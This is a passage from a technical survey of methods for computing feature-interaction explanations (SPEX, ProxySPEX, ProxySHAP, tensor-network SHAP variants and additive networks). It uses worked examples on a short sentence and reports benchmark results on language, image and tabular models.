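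A shift flips one word in every mask, removing it where it was present and adding it where it was missing. This reverses the sign of every coefficient whose group contains that word and leaves the others unchanged.

The sets {not} and {bad, film} give the same four masks as the pools above. After we shift "bad", the masks become "bad", "not bad", "film" and "not film", with scores of −3, 2, 0 and −1.

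| Fourier coefficients in the sum | Before the shift | After shifting "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| empty, bad with film | −0.75 | −0.5 |
| not, all three | −1.25 | −1 |
| film, bad | 0.25 | 0 |
| not with film, not with bad | 1.75 | −1.5 |

The last sum, for example, is (0 + 1 + 4 + 2)/4 = 1.75 before the shift and (−3 − 2 − 0 − 1)/4 = −1.5 after it. The sign reverses, so the large coefficient belongs to the group with "bad" in it. Half the difference between the two values is 1.625, which equals F(not, bad). The second sum keeps its sign, so its large coefficient belongs to "not" alone. With three words, these two rounds use all eight masks, so the method saves no model runs.

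The decoding step identifies the words in each coefficient's group. Shifting one word at a time would take 100 shifts for 100 words. Shifting several words together is faster. A coefficient then changes sign if its group contains an odd number of the shifted words. If every group had just one word, seven shifts would be enough. We could number the words from 1 to 100 in binary and use one shift for each binary digit, shifting all the words that have a 1 in that place. A coefficient's sign would change in the shifts where its word's number has a 1, so the seven signs would identify the word.

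With larger groups, the signs can be ambiguous. For example, words 1 and 2 together produce the same signs as word 3 alone. SPEX therefore chooses its shifts using a BCH code, a type of error-correcting code from digital communication. The code adds check digits to a message so that the receiver can work out which digits arrived wrong. In SPEX, the members of the group take the place of the wrong digits. No two groups of up to t inputs give the same signs, and the number of shifts for n inputs is only about t · log₂(n). With t = 5 and 100 inputs, it is 40.

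Some signs will be wrong because the small coefficients in a sum act as noise. Kang and colleagues prove that basic decoding works whenever the group's size plus the number of wrong signs is at most t. With t = 5, it can recover a pair despite three wrong signs, but it can recover a group of five only if every sign is right. To decode beyond this limit, the full algorithm also tries reversing the least certain signs. It accepts a group only if the predicted signs closely match the observed sums and the group belongs in the sum being decoded.

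SPEX repeats the folding with three different collections of random sets, so it can subtract a coefficient found in one folding from a sum in another. Suppose the second collection has the sets {not} and {film}, so that none of its unshifted masks contains "bad". The scores are then 0, −1, 0 and −1, and the sum that contains the coefficients of "not" and of "not" with "bad" is (0 + 1 + 0 + 1)/4 = 0.5. Shifting "bad" changes it to −2.75. A sum with one large coefficient would keep roughly the same size under a shift, so this one must have more than one. The first folding already gave 1.625 for "not" with "bad", and subtracting that from 0.5 leaves −1.125, the coefficient of "not".

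Each subtraction may leave another sum with a single large coefficient, so the algorithm goes back to decoding until it finds nothing new.

These choices determine the number of runs. For 100 inputs, three foldings of 256 masks each, in one unshifted and 40 shifted versions, require 31,488 runs. Reducing b from 8 to 6 lowers this to 7,872. *ProxySPEX* gives about 20,000 runs for 100 inputs and interactions up to order 5. Computing all Möbius coefficients up to order 5 exactly would take about 79 million. The number of runs SPEX needs grows slowly with the number of inputs, reaching 43,008 for 1,000 to 2,000 inputs at b = 8. SPEX fixes all its masks in advance, so the model runs can be done in parallel.

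### What interactions add to R² on language models

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on three datasets. The first was a set of 160 film reviews, which DistilBERT, a small classifier, rated using words as inputs. The other two were HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles, and DROP, whose questions require counting, adding or sorting facts in a paragraph. For both, the model was Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, and the inputs were sentences for HotpotQA and words for DROP. A placeholder token replaced each masked input. The R² values come from 10,000 random test masks per example, with b = 8.

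The table compares SPEX with the better of two additive explanations (LIME and a least-squares fit of single scores). Where methods that list all groups could run, it also compares SPEX with the best of them.

| Dataset | Inputs | Additive | Listing all groups | SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 8–15 | 0.84 | 1.00 (order 4) | 1.00 |
| Film reviews | 16–31 | 0.75 | 0.98 (order 3) | 0.97 |
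| Film reviews | 32–63 | 0.68 | 0.90 (order 2) | 0.93 |
| Film reviews | 256–511 | 0.62 | | 0.76 |
| Film reviews | 1,024–2,047 | 0.59 | | 0.71 |
| HotpotQA | 8–15 | 0.38 | 0.84 (order 4) | 0.87 |
| HotpotQA | 16–31 | 0.49 | 0.72 (order 3) | 0.67 |
| HotpotQA | 64–127 | 0.53 | | 0.63 |
| DROP | 32–63 | 0.29 | 0.53 (order 2) | 0.58 |
| DROP | 256–511 | 0.44 | | 0.48 |
| DROP | 512–1,023 | 0.48 | | 0.55 |

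Interactions matter most for short inputs and for questions that require combining facts. On HotpotQA with 8 to 15 sentences, single scores leave more than half of the variance unexplained, while SPEX leaves 13 percent. On film reviews, the advantage of SPEX over single scores shrinks with length, from 0.25 at 32 to 63 words to 0.12 above 1,024 words.

When all the low-order terms can be listed, fitting them directly sometimes works better than SPEX, as it does for single sentences, pairs and triples on HotpotQA inputs with 16 to 31 sentences. SPEX also leaves a third to a half of the variance unexplained on most of the longer question-answering inputs. The unexplained part could be many small terms, or large terms that the search failed to decode, and we can't tell which from R².

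For reviews of more than 1,024 words, SPEX kept 82 terms on average, so most words appeared in no term. It still predicted the model's output on masked reviews better than an additive fit with a term for every word. Shapley values did far worse, with an R² of −17, because they have to add up to the output for the full review rather than predict the outputs for masked ones.

In HotpotQA, people have marked the sentences needed to answer each question. In one example with 128 sentences, and therefore 341,376 possible triples, the largest three-way term SPEX found was for the three marked sentences. On inputs short enough to compare, SPEX also recovered more of the marked sentences than third-order Faith-Shap or Faith-Banzhaf.

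Another case involved an altered trolley problem, in which the trolley is heading away from the five people and nobody needs to pull the lever. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini got it wrong 92.1 percent of the time. Shapley values attributed the errors to the two occurrences of "trolley", whereas SPEX found a negative four-way term for both occurrences together with "pulling" and "lever". Kang and colleagues suggest that the model may be overfitted to the original puzzle, but didn't test this by changing those words. They did run such a test on Llama 3.2, after SPEX gave negative scores to many words in an irrelevant last sentence about stretching. Deleting that sentence raised the model's accuracy from 11.8 to 20.8 percent.

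### Large terms that come with their subsets

The proofs for the sparse Möbius transform assumed that large terms are scattered at random. Kang and colleagues noted that if the terms' positions are related, finding one gives information about the others. For example, ProxySPEX uses the fact that when a group has a large Fourier coefficient, the smaller groups inside it often do too.

The direct subset rate measures how often this happens among the k largest Fourier coefficients. Each coefficient's group is scored by removing one input at a time and finding the fraction of the resulting smaller groups that are also among the k. The rate is the average of these scores, with the empty group counted as 1. In the running example, the three largest coefficients belong to "not" with "bad", to "not", and to the empty group. The pair scores ½ because "not" is among the three groups but "bad" isn't.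 "Not" scores 1 because removing it leaves the empty group, which is also among the three. The rate is therefore (½ + 1 + 1)/3, or 83 percent.

*ProxySPEX* measured the rate on 20 samples from film-review and image-caption tasks, after running SPEX on each until R² exceeded 0.9. The rate stayed above 80 percent for every value of k tested. For nearly all of the large terms, one could also build up the group one input at a time, with each intermediate group also on the list.

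Some of this follows from the definition, because each one-word group scores 1 as long as the empty group is on the list. If a list had the empty group, 69 one-word groups and 30 pairs made up entirely of other words, the rate would be 70 percent without any real hierarchy. The samples also include only cases that SPEX could explain well.

The choice of basis also affects the direct subset rate. The Fourier expansion of an AND among three words has eight coefficients of equal size, one for each subset, so a model with a single AND term has a perfect rate. The same model has only one term in the Möbius basis, with no terms for the smaller subsets. A high rate therefore doesn't mean that individual words have an effect by themselves. The search relies only on the coefficients occurring together.

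### Reading interactions from decision trees

ProxySPEX fits a cheap model to the masked scores and reads the interactions from that proxy model. The proxy is a set of gradient-boosted trees. A decision tree predicts a score by asking whether particular words are present, one after another, and boosting adds trees one at a time, each fitted to the errors that remain. The procedure is:

1. Draw random masks that keep each input with probability one half, and run the model on them.
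2. Fit the trees, choosing settings such as their depth and number by cross-validation.
3. Convert the trees exactly into Fourier coefficients.
4. Keep only the largest coefficients. About 200 were enough to match the full set's R² on the two tasks tested.
5. Fit the values of the remaining coefficients to the masked scores again, if this lowers the cross-validation error.

Step 3 works from the leaves of each tree upwards. A leaf has only a constant. Where a tree splits on word i, let a and p be a group's coefficients in the "absent" and "present" branches. The combined tree has coefficient (a + p)/2 for that group and (a − p)/2 for the group with word i added.

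Suppose a tree for the running example asks about "not" and then about "bad", and each of its four leaves predicts the average score with and without "film". The leaf values are 0 when both words are absent, −1 with only "not", −3.5 with only "bad", and 2 with both. In the branch without "not", the question about "bad" gives a constant of (0 − 3.5)/2 = −1.75 and a coefficient for "bad" of (0 + 3.5)/2 = 1.75. In the branch with "not", these are 0.5 and −1.5. Combining the branches gives:

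- the empty group: (−1.75 + 0.5)/2 = −0.625
- not: (−1.75 − 0.5)/2 = −1.125
- bad: (1.75 − 1.5)/2 = 0.125
- not with bad: (1.75 + 1.5)/2 = 1.625

These are the Fourier coefficients in the earlier table. The tree lacks the four coefficients that involve "film", but its R² is still 0.984.

Trees suit hierarchical interactions because they grow greedily: at each step, the algorithm chooses the split that reduces the error most. If "not" has a large coefficient of its own, the tree is likely to split on it first, which makes the effect of "bad" easy to detect within each branch. In *ProxySPEX*'s comparison on film reviews and artificial hierarchical functions, boosted trees did much better than random forests, small neural networks and additive fits.

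### What ProxySPEX found with fewer runs

*ProxySPEX* used four datasets with longer inputs.

| Dataset | Model | Inputs | Number of inputs | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | DistilBERT | words | 256–512 | 20 |
| HotpotQA | Llama | sentences | 64–128 | 50 |
| DROP | Llama | words | 256–512 | 50 |
| MS-COCO, photographs with captions | CLIP | image patches and words | 60–85 | 50 |

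(The main text names 8-billion-parameter Llama models, but the appendix gives the 3-billion-parameter model used for SPEX.) The number of masks for n inputs was α · n · log₂(n), with α set to 2, 4, 6 or 8, so 100 inputs would take between 1,329 and 5,315 runs. The formula comes from the theory of sparse regression, and the paper presents it only as a rule of thumb.

On film reviews and captions, ProxySPEX reached the same R² as SPEX with about a tenth of the runs. Averaged over the datasets, its R² was roughly 15 to 25 percent higher than that of a sparse additive fit. ProxySPEX kept improving with more runs, whereas the additive fit soon stopped improving. With so few runs, SPEX matched the additive fit only at the larger values of α. Including the time to fit the trees, ProxySPEX was about three times as fast as SPEX on film reviews and five times as fast on captions. The speedup is smaller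 than the reduction in runs because these models are quick to run.

A second test used each explanation to choose the r inputs whose removal would change the model's output the most. Interactions matter because the effect of removing a word depends on what else is missing. In "not bad film", removing "not" and "bad" changes the score by 2, and removing "not" and "film" changes it by 5. The best additive fit predicts a change of 2 in both cases. ProxySPEX produces only a few hundred terms, so standard optimisation software can find the best set quickly. Removing the inputs it selected changed the output over 20 percent more than removing those selected by the additive fit.

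The same method can explain parts of a network. *ProxySPEX* treated attention heads in Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) as the inputs and accuracy on questions about American history as the score. It studied three groups of 96 heads, one each from the early, middle and late layers. For each group, it switched off random sets of heads 5,000 times, which took about two and a half hours on one processor. When only a given number of heads could be kept, the sets chosen by ProxySPEX gave higher test accuracy than those chosen by the additive fit or the best of 5,000 random sets. Interactions between heads in the same layer made up a larger share of the squared coefficients in the later layers.

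The test set had only 111 questions, so each question changes accuracy by 0.9 points and small differences between the methods mean little. The scores used to select the heads came from 120 other questions in the same subject, and the results may not extend to other tasks.

Another study used the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard image dataset, as inputs. The score was how confidently a trained network classified one test image. Each run required training a new network on half of the images, and the study reused 300,000 such networks from earlier work. The largest negative interactions were mostly between near-duplicates. This is plausible because a second copy of an image adds little to the first, but the paper only gives examples and doesn't measure how often the pattern holds.

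### Correcting the proxy

The coefficients that ProxySPEX extracts describe the trees, which may differ from the model. The method of Thies and colleagues, ProxySHAP, estimates the difference. Shapley and Banzhaf interaction scores are linear, so

score of the model = score of the trees + score of (model − trees).

The first part is exact. For the second, ProxySHAP applies SHAP-IQ to the errors that the trees make on the sampled masks. If the trees fit well, these errors are small, and the correction has little random error.

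It also gives a faster way to compute interactions from trees. A mask reaches a leaf only if it contains every word in one set, R, and no word in another set, L. A leaf with value c therefore adds c to the Möbius coefficient of R. For every larger group formed by adding words from L, it adds c if the number of added words is even and −c if it is odd. In the tree above, the leaves contribute 0, +1, +3.5 and +2 to "not" with "bad". The total is 6.5, which is the Banzhaf interaction found earlier. The time per group is proportional to the size of the tree, whereas the number of Fourier coefficients can grow like 4^d with the tree's depth d. In most of the paper's tests, the new method was from 2 to more than 10,000 times as fast.

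The correction makes the estimate consistent, so it becomes exact once the sample contains all 2^n masks, but with realistic samples it can make the estimate worse. The variance bound of n^(k−1) divided by the number of runs also applies to the correction, though not strictly, because ProxySHAP uses the same masks to fit the trees and to correct them. Using separate masks avoided this problem but gave less accurate results. In tests on tabular data, the correction improved Shapley scores for pairs with up to 90 inputs if there were enough runs, but it made scores for triples worse above 30 inputs. Thies and colleagues recommend using it mainly below 30 inputs, or when the number of runs is much larger than n^(k−1).

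In a comparison on 54 datasets of tables, images, text, molecules and captioned photographs, ProxySHAP usually had the lowest error, often by several orders of magnitude. The main exception was for interactions between pairs when there were around 30 inputs and many model runs, where KernelSHAP-IQ was sometimes better. On 200 captioned photographs with 60 to 72 inputs each, ProxySHAP without the correction explained CLIP better than ProxySPEX or a regression designed for that model. Adding the correction made ProxySHAP take about ten times as long and didn't improve the explanations.

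The comparison with ProxySPEX is not entirely even. It used default tree settings, whereas *ProxySPEX* had tuned its trees for each example, and it kept only enough of the largest coefficients to make up 95 percent of the total squared size. When Thies and colleagues raised this cutoff, the two methods' results became more alike, although on one dataset even 99.9 percent made little difference.

For tables with more than 25 columns, the model being explained was a set of boosted trees, because the exact answer would otherwise have taken too much computation. This includes the two datasets with more than 1,600 columns, which are the evidence that ProxySHAP works with thousands of inputs. ProxySHAP's proxy is also made of trees, which are naturally good at imitating other trees. The ProxySHAP paper acknowledges this problem and reports that the method also did well on other kinds of model,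 but those had fewer inputs. Tensor networks are another possible proxy.

### When large terms are numerous or isolated

All these search methods assume that a few terms are large. For example, a model with 100 inputs might instead add +1 or −1, chosen at random, for each of the 4,950 pairs. In the Fourier basis, single inputs account for about two thirds of the variance and pairs for the rest, but each pair accounts for less than 0.01 percent. An explanation limited to 200 terms could include all 100 single inputs and 100 of the pairs, for an R² of about 0.67.

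More runs of SPEX at b = 8 would not help, because each of its 256 sums would contain about 19 pairs of equal size, and the signs wouldn't identify any one of them. A plain least-squares fit of all single inputs and pairs would recover the model exactly from as few as 5,051 suitable masks, fewer than SPEX uses even at b = 6.

SPEX has some trouble well before this point. With 100 large terms spread at random over 256 sums, about 68 percent of the terms would be alone in their sum in any one folding, which is enough to start the subtraction. With 1,000 large terms, only about 2 percent would be alone.

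Trees also have trouble finding a large term when none of its subsets has a large term. Suppose five words have a joint parity effect and no smaller group of them has any effect. Splitting on up to four of the words doesn't reduce a tree's error, so the tree would have to choose four of them by chance before the fifth made a difference. *ProxySPEX* confirmed this in a simulation with ten random groups of five inputs, on which boosted trees did poorly. SPEX decodes such a group in the same way as any other, although when t is 5 it can't also correct wrong signs for a group of five. If trained transformers seldom learn parity, as Hahn and Rofin's theory suggests, this weakness of trees may rarely matter for language models.

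Large groups are a problem for both methods, partly because of the masks. Suppose the output rises by 1 only when ten particular words are all present. A mask that keeps each word with probability one half contains all ten one time in 1,024, so the effect would appear in about five of 5,315 random masks. A model that missed the effect would have almost the same R², even though the effect is always present in the full text. ProxySHAP draws every mask size equally often, so one mask in 11 contains all ten words. That gives its trees many more examples to learn from, but they still have to pick out the ten words.

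## Models whose interaction terms can be computed without enumeration

A search for a few large terms fails on a model that adds +1 or −1 for every pair of 100 inputs, because all the pair terms are the same size. But if we know how a model combines its inputs, we may not need a search or a list of all masks. Suppose the output of a model with 100 inputs starts at 1 and doubles for each input present. The sum of its outputs over all 2^100 masks is (1 + 2)^100 = 3^100, because each input contributes a factor of 1 when missing and 2 when present.

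Few models are a single product of numbers. Tensor networks extend this form by multiplying small matrices instead. Additive networks sum the outputs of small networks that each take only a few inputs.

### A table of scores as a chain of matrices

A tensor is a table of numbers with any number of dimensions. A model's scores for every way of masking n inputs form a tensor with n dimensions of length 2, since each input is either missing or present. A tensor network stores such a table as several smaller ones and recovers each entry by multiplying and adding their numbers. In the simplest layout, a chain called a tensor train, every input has one matrix for when it is missing and one for when it is present. Choosing the matrix that matches each input's state and multiplying them from left to right gives the score.

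These matrices store the eight scores of "not bad film":

| Word | Missing | Present |
|---|---|---|
| not | row (1, 0) | row (0, 1) |
| bad | matrix with rows (0, 0) and (−1, 0) | matrix with rows (−3, −1) and (2, 0) |
| film | column (1, 0) | column (1, 1) |

For "bad film", we multiply (1, 0) by the "present" matrix of "bad", which gives (−3, −1). Here −3 is the score so far, and −1 is the change that "film" would make. Multiplying (−3, −1) by the column (1, 1) gives −3 − 1 = −4, the correct score.

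This chain has 16 numbers, twice as many as the scores it stores, so a chain saves space only when there are more inputs. With 100 inputs and 10 × 10 matrices, a chain has about 20,000 numbers, compared with 2^100 in the full table. Storage grows in proportion to the number of inputs as long as the matrices stay the same size.

To sum the scores over all masks, we add each word's two matrices and then multiply the results:

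(1, 1) × [rows (−3, −1) and (1, 0)] × column (2, 1) = (−2, −1) × column (2, 1) = −5.

The product of sums expands into one product for each of the eight masks, so it equals the sum of the eight scores. Dividing by 8 gives −0.625, the constant Fourier coefficient found earlier. For 100 words, computing the sum this way takes 99 multiplications instead of 2^100 additions.

Computing Möbius coefficients requires only a small change. We use the "present" matrix minus the "missing" matrix for each word in the group, and the "missing" matrix for every other word. The differences for "not" and "bad" multiply to (6, 1). Multiplying this by the "missing" matrix for "film" gives 6, the pair's coefficient. Multiplying it instead by the difference for "film", the column (0, 1), gives 1, the triple's coefficient.

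### When the matrices stay small

The size of the matrices depends on how much information about the earlier inputs must be carried forward to the later ones. We can cut the chain at any point and write the scores as a grid, with a row for each mask of the earlier inputs and a column for each mask of the later ones. The rank of the grid is the largest number of rows we can pick so that none is a linear combination of the others. The vector that crosses the cut must have at least that many entries.

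| Model with 100 inputs | Nonzero Möbius terms | Longest vector needed |
|---|---|---|
| Adds one effect per input | 100 | 2 |
| Outputs 1 when an odd number of inputs are present | 2^100 − 1 | 2 |
| Adds +1 or −1 for every pair | 4,950 | at most 52 |
| Outputs 1 when at least one copy of each of 50 repeated facts is present | about 7 × 10^23 | 2 to 2^50, depending on the order of the inputs |

Assuming that a model can be written as a chain of small matrices is different from assuming low order or sparsity. No low-order explanation can capture parity, but a chain can compute it by tracking only whether the count so far is odd or even. The model with random pairs, on which SPEX fails, can be written as a chain with fewer than 200,000 numbers.

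The last row shows how the assumption can fail. Suppose a text states 50 facts in its first half and repeats them in the same order in its second half. At the midpoint, the chain has to pass on which of the 50 facts are still missing, and there are 2^50 possibilities. If we reorder the inputs so that the two copies of each fact are next to each other, the chain can pass on just two numbers.

### TN-SHAP

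We rarely know the matrices of a trained network, so we have to fit a tensor network to its outputs. *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (Heidari, Li and Rabusseau, 2026) introduces a version called TN-SHAP, which fits one tensor network to the model's behaviour around a group of 100 similar inputs. A small neural network converts each input value into a learned number. The tensor network then combines these numbers in a tree that merges two branches at a time and passes on vectors of 16 numbers. In the paper's tests on tables with 8 to 10 columns, fitting took about 250 model runs per group.

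Shapley values can then come from a few evaluations of the fitted network. For the Shapley value of "not", we use its "present" matrix minus its "missing" one. For every other word we use the "missing" matrix plus t times the "present" one. In the running example the product is

−1 + 4t + 6t².

Each word present contributes a factor of t, so the powers of t sort the masks by size. The coefficients −1, 4 and 6 are the total changes from adding "not" when zero, one or two other words are present. The Shapley value weights them by 1/3, 1/6 and 1/3, which gives 2.33 as before. For n inputs the polynomial has n coefficients, so evaluating it at n values of t determines them all.

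Computing one Shapley value takes 2n evaluations of the tensor network, and scoring one group of k inputs takes 2^k · (n − k + 1). The number of groups stays the same, so with 100 inputs, scoring a single pair takes 396 evaluations and scoring all 4,950 pairs takes almost two million. None of these evaluations require running the original model.

The results are exact for the tensor network, but not necessarily for the model. If the tensor network's score is within ε of the model's for every masked input, each Shapley value is off by at most 2ε, and the score of a group of k inputs is off by at most 2^k · ε.

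On a diabetes dataset, Heidari and colleagues compared estimated scores with exact ones by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of scores are proportional. TN-SHAP reached 0.994 for single inputs, 0.637 for pairs and 0.143 for triples. KernelSHAP-IQ, the least-squares estimator, reached 0.980, 0.633 and 0.175 with 1,000 model runs. The dataset's ten inputs have only 1,024 masks, so 1,000 runs should have brought KernelSHAP-IQ close to the exact answer at every order. Its low similarities for pairs and triples suggest that its scores differed from the reference for some other reason, which makes the comparison hard to interpret.

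TN-SHAP's reported speedup of 25 to 1,000 times excludes fitting time. On the diabetes data, an explanation took 3 to 5 milliseconds, plus 65 milliseconds for its share of the fitting. With fitting included, TN-SHAP was 1.3 to about 10 times as fast as KernelSHAP-IQ.

Another test fitted trees of different sizes to a larger tree network whose interactions could be computed exactly. The table gives the R² of the recovered scores.

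| Vector size | Single inputs | Pairs | Triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.895 | 0.853 | 0.731 |
| 3 | 0.963 | 0.903 | 0.736 |
| 4 | 0.964 | 0.962 | 0.911 |
| 5 | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.990 |
| 8 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

When the vectors are too small, scores for triples lose the most accuracy, so accurate scores for single features don't show that the interaction scores are accurate. The target was itself a tensor network, which favours the method. Heidari and colleagues also report difficulties with real networks whose behaviour changes sharply between nearby inputs. For these networks, they recommend larger vectors, more flexible input conversions or a smaller neighbourhood.

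### Matching the layout to a graph

A chain suits text, but a molecule has no natural first or last atom. *TN-SHAP-G* (Heidari and Rabusseau, 2026) gives the tensor network the same shape as the input graph, with a small table for each atom and a shared dimension for each chemical bond. It fits the network directly to the scores for masked versions of one molecule, replacing masked atoms' features with average values.

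The rank limit from the chain applies to any division of the graph into two parts. The product of the dimensions of the connections between the parts must be at least the rank of the grid between them. For atoms in a ring, every division into two arcs cuts two connections. Two connections of dimension 5 can allow a rank of up to 25, whereas a chain needs a single connection of dimension 25 to reach that rank.

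The amount of computation also depends on the graph's treewidth, a measure of how far it is from being a tree. A tree has a treewidth of 1, a ring has 2, and n fully connected nodes have n − 1. For connections of size χ and treewidth τ, the computation needed for all Shapley values and the interactions between neighbouring atoms grows with χ^(τ+1) and with the square of the number of atoms. Many molecules have a low treewidth, but for a graph that connects every word in a sentence to every other word, the computation would grow exponentially with the number of words.

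On molecules with up to 20 atoms from a dataset on genetic mutations, the cosine similarity to exact scores was 0.993 for single atoms and 0.969 for pairs. For triples, it was 0.48 with uniformly random training masks and rose to 0.91 when masks that differ only in two or three neighbouring atoms were added.

Fitting a network to each molecule is slow. For a single query on a molecule of this size, TN-SHAP-G took 198 seconds on average, compared with 12 seconds for GraphSHAP-IQ, an exact method for graph neural networks. TN-SHAP-G was faster on most molecules after 50 repeated queries, or after more than five with a fit that used less compute. But old scores can be saved, so the usual reason to query the same molecule again is to get scores for new groups.

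### TT-FSI: compressing the formula

*TT-FSI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) applies the same mathematics to the formula for Faith-Shap, the least-squares interaction index, and leaves the scores uncompressed. It starts from the Faith-Shap solution in Möbius terms, which adds a share of each large group's coefficient to the smaller groups inside it. Kim and Lee estimate that computing this directly takes about d^k · 2^d steps for d inputs and terms up to order k.

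The share depends only on the sizes of the two groups, so a program can go through the inputs one at a time and keep two counts, how many so far are in the small group and how many are in the large one. Each possible pair of counts has one entry in the vector that passes along the chain, so the vector has at most about k · d entries. An earlier method, IT-SHAP, computes the Shapley-Taylor index with a single count.

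At order 3, TT-FSI took 25 milliseconds for 14 inputs, compared with 2 seconds for shapiq's exact mode and 7 seconds for a direct calculation. For 20 inputs it took 8 seconds, while shapiq ran out of memory and the direct calculation ran for more than an hour. TT-FSI's scores matched those from the direct calculation to within rounding error.

The speedup comes more from the implementation than from the theory. TT-FSI's proven bound is k² · d³ · 2^d steps, which at order 3 is nine times the direct formula's d³ · 2^d. TT-FSI is faster in practice because most entries in its matrices are zero, and because the direct program used for comparison looped over all 4^d pairs of masks. We could also avoid tensors by multiplying the Möbius coefficients by the right share for each small-group size and adding them up with a standard fast transform, which takes about (k + 1) · d · 2^d steps.

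These calculations all start from the 2^d masked scores, so 20 inputs still require about a million model runs. Kim and Lee put the limit at about 25 inputs.

### Splitting a tensor network by degree

A tensor network can also be the model itself. In *Interaction Decompositions for Tensor Network Regression*, Convy and Whaley (2022) trained tensor networks to classify 8 × 8 pixel images. These models output a weighted sum of all 2^64 possible products of different pixels, with weights that come from small shared tables. The number of pixels in a product, called its degree, corresponds to interaction order.

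We can separate the degrees by multiplying every pixel by a marker z and collecting the powers of z in the output. For the words in "not bad film", this gives −4z + 5z² + z³, so the single words contribute −4, the pairs 5 and the triple 1. Convy and Whaley's procedure keeps these powers separate during the ordinary multiplication, so splitting a model with m inputs takes at most about m² times as much computation as running it.

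Their models used many degrees. On handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset), accuracy kept improving until they added the terms up to degree 31 for ring-shaped networks and degree 38 for trees. On pictures of clothing (Fashion MNIST), it kept improving up to degree 44 for rings and 54 for trees. Most degrees, used alone, classified images no better than chance. In the clothing models, some middle degrees made contributions with magnitudes of 100 to 10,000, but the final output was between about 0 and 1, so these contributions must have largely cancelled.

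They then trained new networks that used only products up to a chosen degree. The table gives the tree networks' accuracy in percent.

| Highest degree kept | Digits, cut after training | Digits, trained with the limit | Clothing, cut after training | Clothing, trained with the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.7 | 84.8 | 17.8 | 71.6 |
| 2 | 42 | 96.4 | 21.0 | 80.1 |
| 4 | 61 | 98.4 | 21 | 82.8 |
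| 8 | 72 | 98.6 | 22 | 83.4 |
| 64 (no limit) | 98.5 | 98.5 | 83.4 | 83.4 |

A model may use high-order interactions even when its task doesn't require them. Truncating the clothing model at degree 8 reduces its accuracy to 22 percent, but a model trained with that limit does as well as the full one. An explanation of the full model still has to include its high-degree terms.

The split also depends on the pixel scale. Convy and Whaley scaled brightness from −0.5 to 0.5, so a medium grey counts as 0, or "missing". If black were 0 instead, the same function would have different terms at each degree, just as the Möbius terms of xy change with the baseline.

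### Networks built as sums of small terms

The most direct way to avoid enumeration is to build the model from the terms we want to read. A neural additive model has one small network per input and adds up their outputs. Its higher-order versions have the form

F(x) = b + sum of f_T(x_T) over a chosen list of groups T,

where each f_T is a small network that reads only the inputs in T, and b is a constant. We can plot a single-input term as a curve and a pairwise term as a heat map. There are no terms for groups outside the list or its subsets.

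The list can still be long, since 90 inputs form 4,005 pairs and 117,480 triples, often more than the number of training examples. *Sparse Interaction Additive Networks via Feature Interaction Detection and Sparse Selection* (2022) therefore partially trains an ordinary neural network and uses it to pick out promising groups. It also assumes heredity, the kind of hierarchy that ProxySPEX relies on. This shortens the search considerably, but the final list could likewise miss a pure parity effect.

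Limiting which groups of features can interact often lowers accuracy only slightly on tabular data. In *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) trained models with single and pairwise terms on nine datasets, once with all pairs and once with a restricted set. Restricting the pairs lowered accuracy from 92.3 to 91.6 percent on bicycle rentals and from 88.9 to 87.8 percent on California house prices, but raised it from 72.5 to 74.1 percent on HELOC, a credit dataset. Raising the maximum order on the bicycle data increased accuracy from 91.6 percent with pairs to 91.8 percent with triples and 93.0 percent with groups of four. The limits on how groups could overlap were loosened at the same time, which may explain some of this gain.

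*INSTASHAP* (Enouen and Liu, 2025) reports that additive models with single or pairwise terms often match the best models on tabular data but fall far behind deep networks at classifying birds in photographs.

### Making the terms unique

Knowing the groups does not uniquely determine the terms. We can add any function of x to the term for x and subtract it from the term for x and y without changing any prediction. Two training runs could therefore produce models that make the same predictions but have different heat maps.

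One remedy is to build functional ANOVA's zero-mean condition into the network. If g(x) and h(y) each average to 0 and the inputs are independent, then g(x) · h(y) averages to 0 over either input. A pairwise term made only of such products can't contain a main effect. If the inputs are dependent, the zero-mean condition is not enough, and the terms need the hierarchical condition described earlier.

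INSTASHAP instead trains the additive model to predict masked scores, adding up only the terms whose inputs are all present under each mask. Moving part of the effect of x into the term for x and y would then make the prediction less accurate when only x is present. Dividing each term equally among its inputs gives the Shapley values, so one run of the additive model gives both the prediction and its explanation.

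Enouen and Liu use conditional averages as the masked scores. They prove that the resulting Shapley values represent a class of models without loss only if functional ANOVA, calculated with the same averages, has no interaction terms for models in the class. The same holds for Faith-Shap up to order k only if there are no interactions above order k. They suggest checking this in practice by training an additive model on the same data. If the additive model is as accurate as the original network, Shapley values are generally trustworthy, and if not, users should be wary.

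Passing this check is weaker evidence than it seems because, as the paper also proves, correlated inputs can create ANOVA interactions in an additive model. In the earlier example of f = x + y, where the inputs agree 80 percent of the time, an additive model fits perfectly. After subtracting the mean, its terms at (1, 0) are +0.5 for x and −0.5 for y, but the Shapley values are +0.8 and −0.8 because x = 1 makes y = 1 more likely. The check can detect interactions that Shapley values would hide, but it can't detect this mixing of correlated inputs.

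### Which questions stay easy

An additive network's Möbius coefficients and Shapley values are easy to compute relative to a fixed baseline if its groups are small, even if they overlap heavily. The masked score is a sum of masked terms, so we can compute the coefficients of each group's term f_T separately and add them up. A model with all 4,950 pairs of 100 inputs needs four evaluations per pair, or 19,800 evaluations of small networks. Conditional averages are harder to compute because they also depend on how the inputs vary together.

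Refaeli and colleagues studied the harder problem of finding the smallest set of inputs that guarantees the prediction. When these inputs are fixed, no allowed change to the others can alter the predicted class. In their experiments, allowed changes stayed within a distance of 0.1 from the original values.

When each term depends on a single input, how far each input could lower the score determines which inputs to fix to guarantee the prediction. Suppose the score is 6, the class changes if it falls below 0, and the four inputs could lower it by 1, 2, 2 and 4. The first three together can lower the score by at most 5, so fixing the fourth is enough. Earlier work that Refaeli and colleagues cite showed that the number of calls to a verifier (a program that proves limits on a network's output) grows only linearly with the size of such a model.

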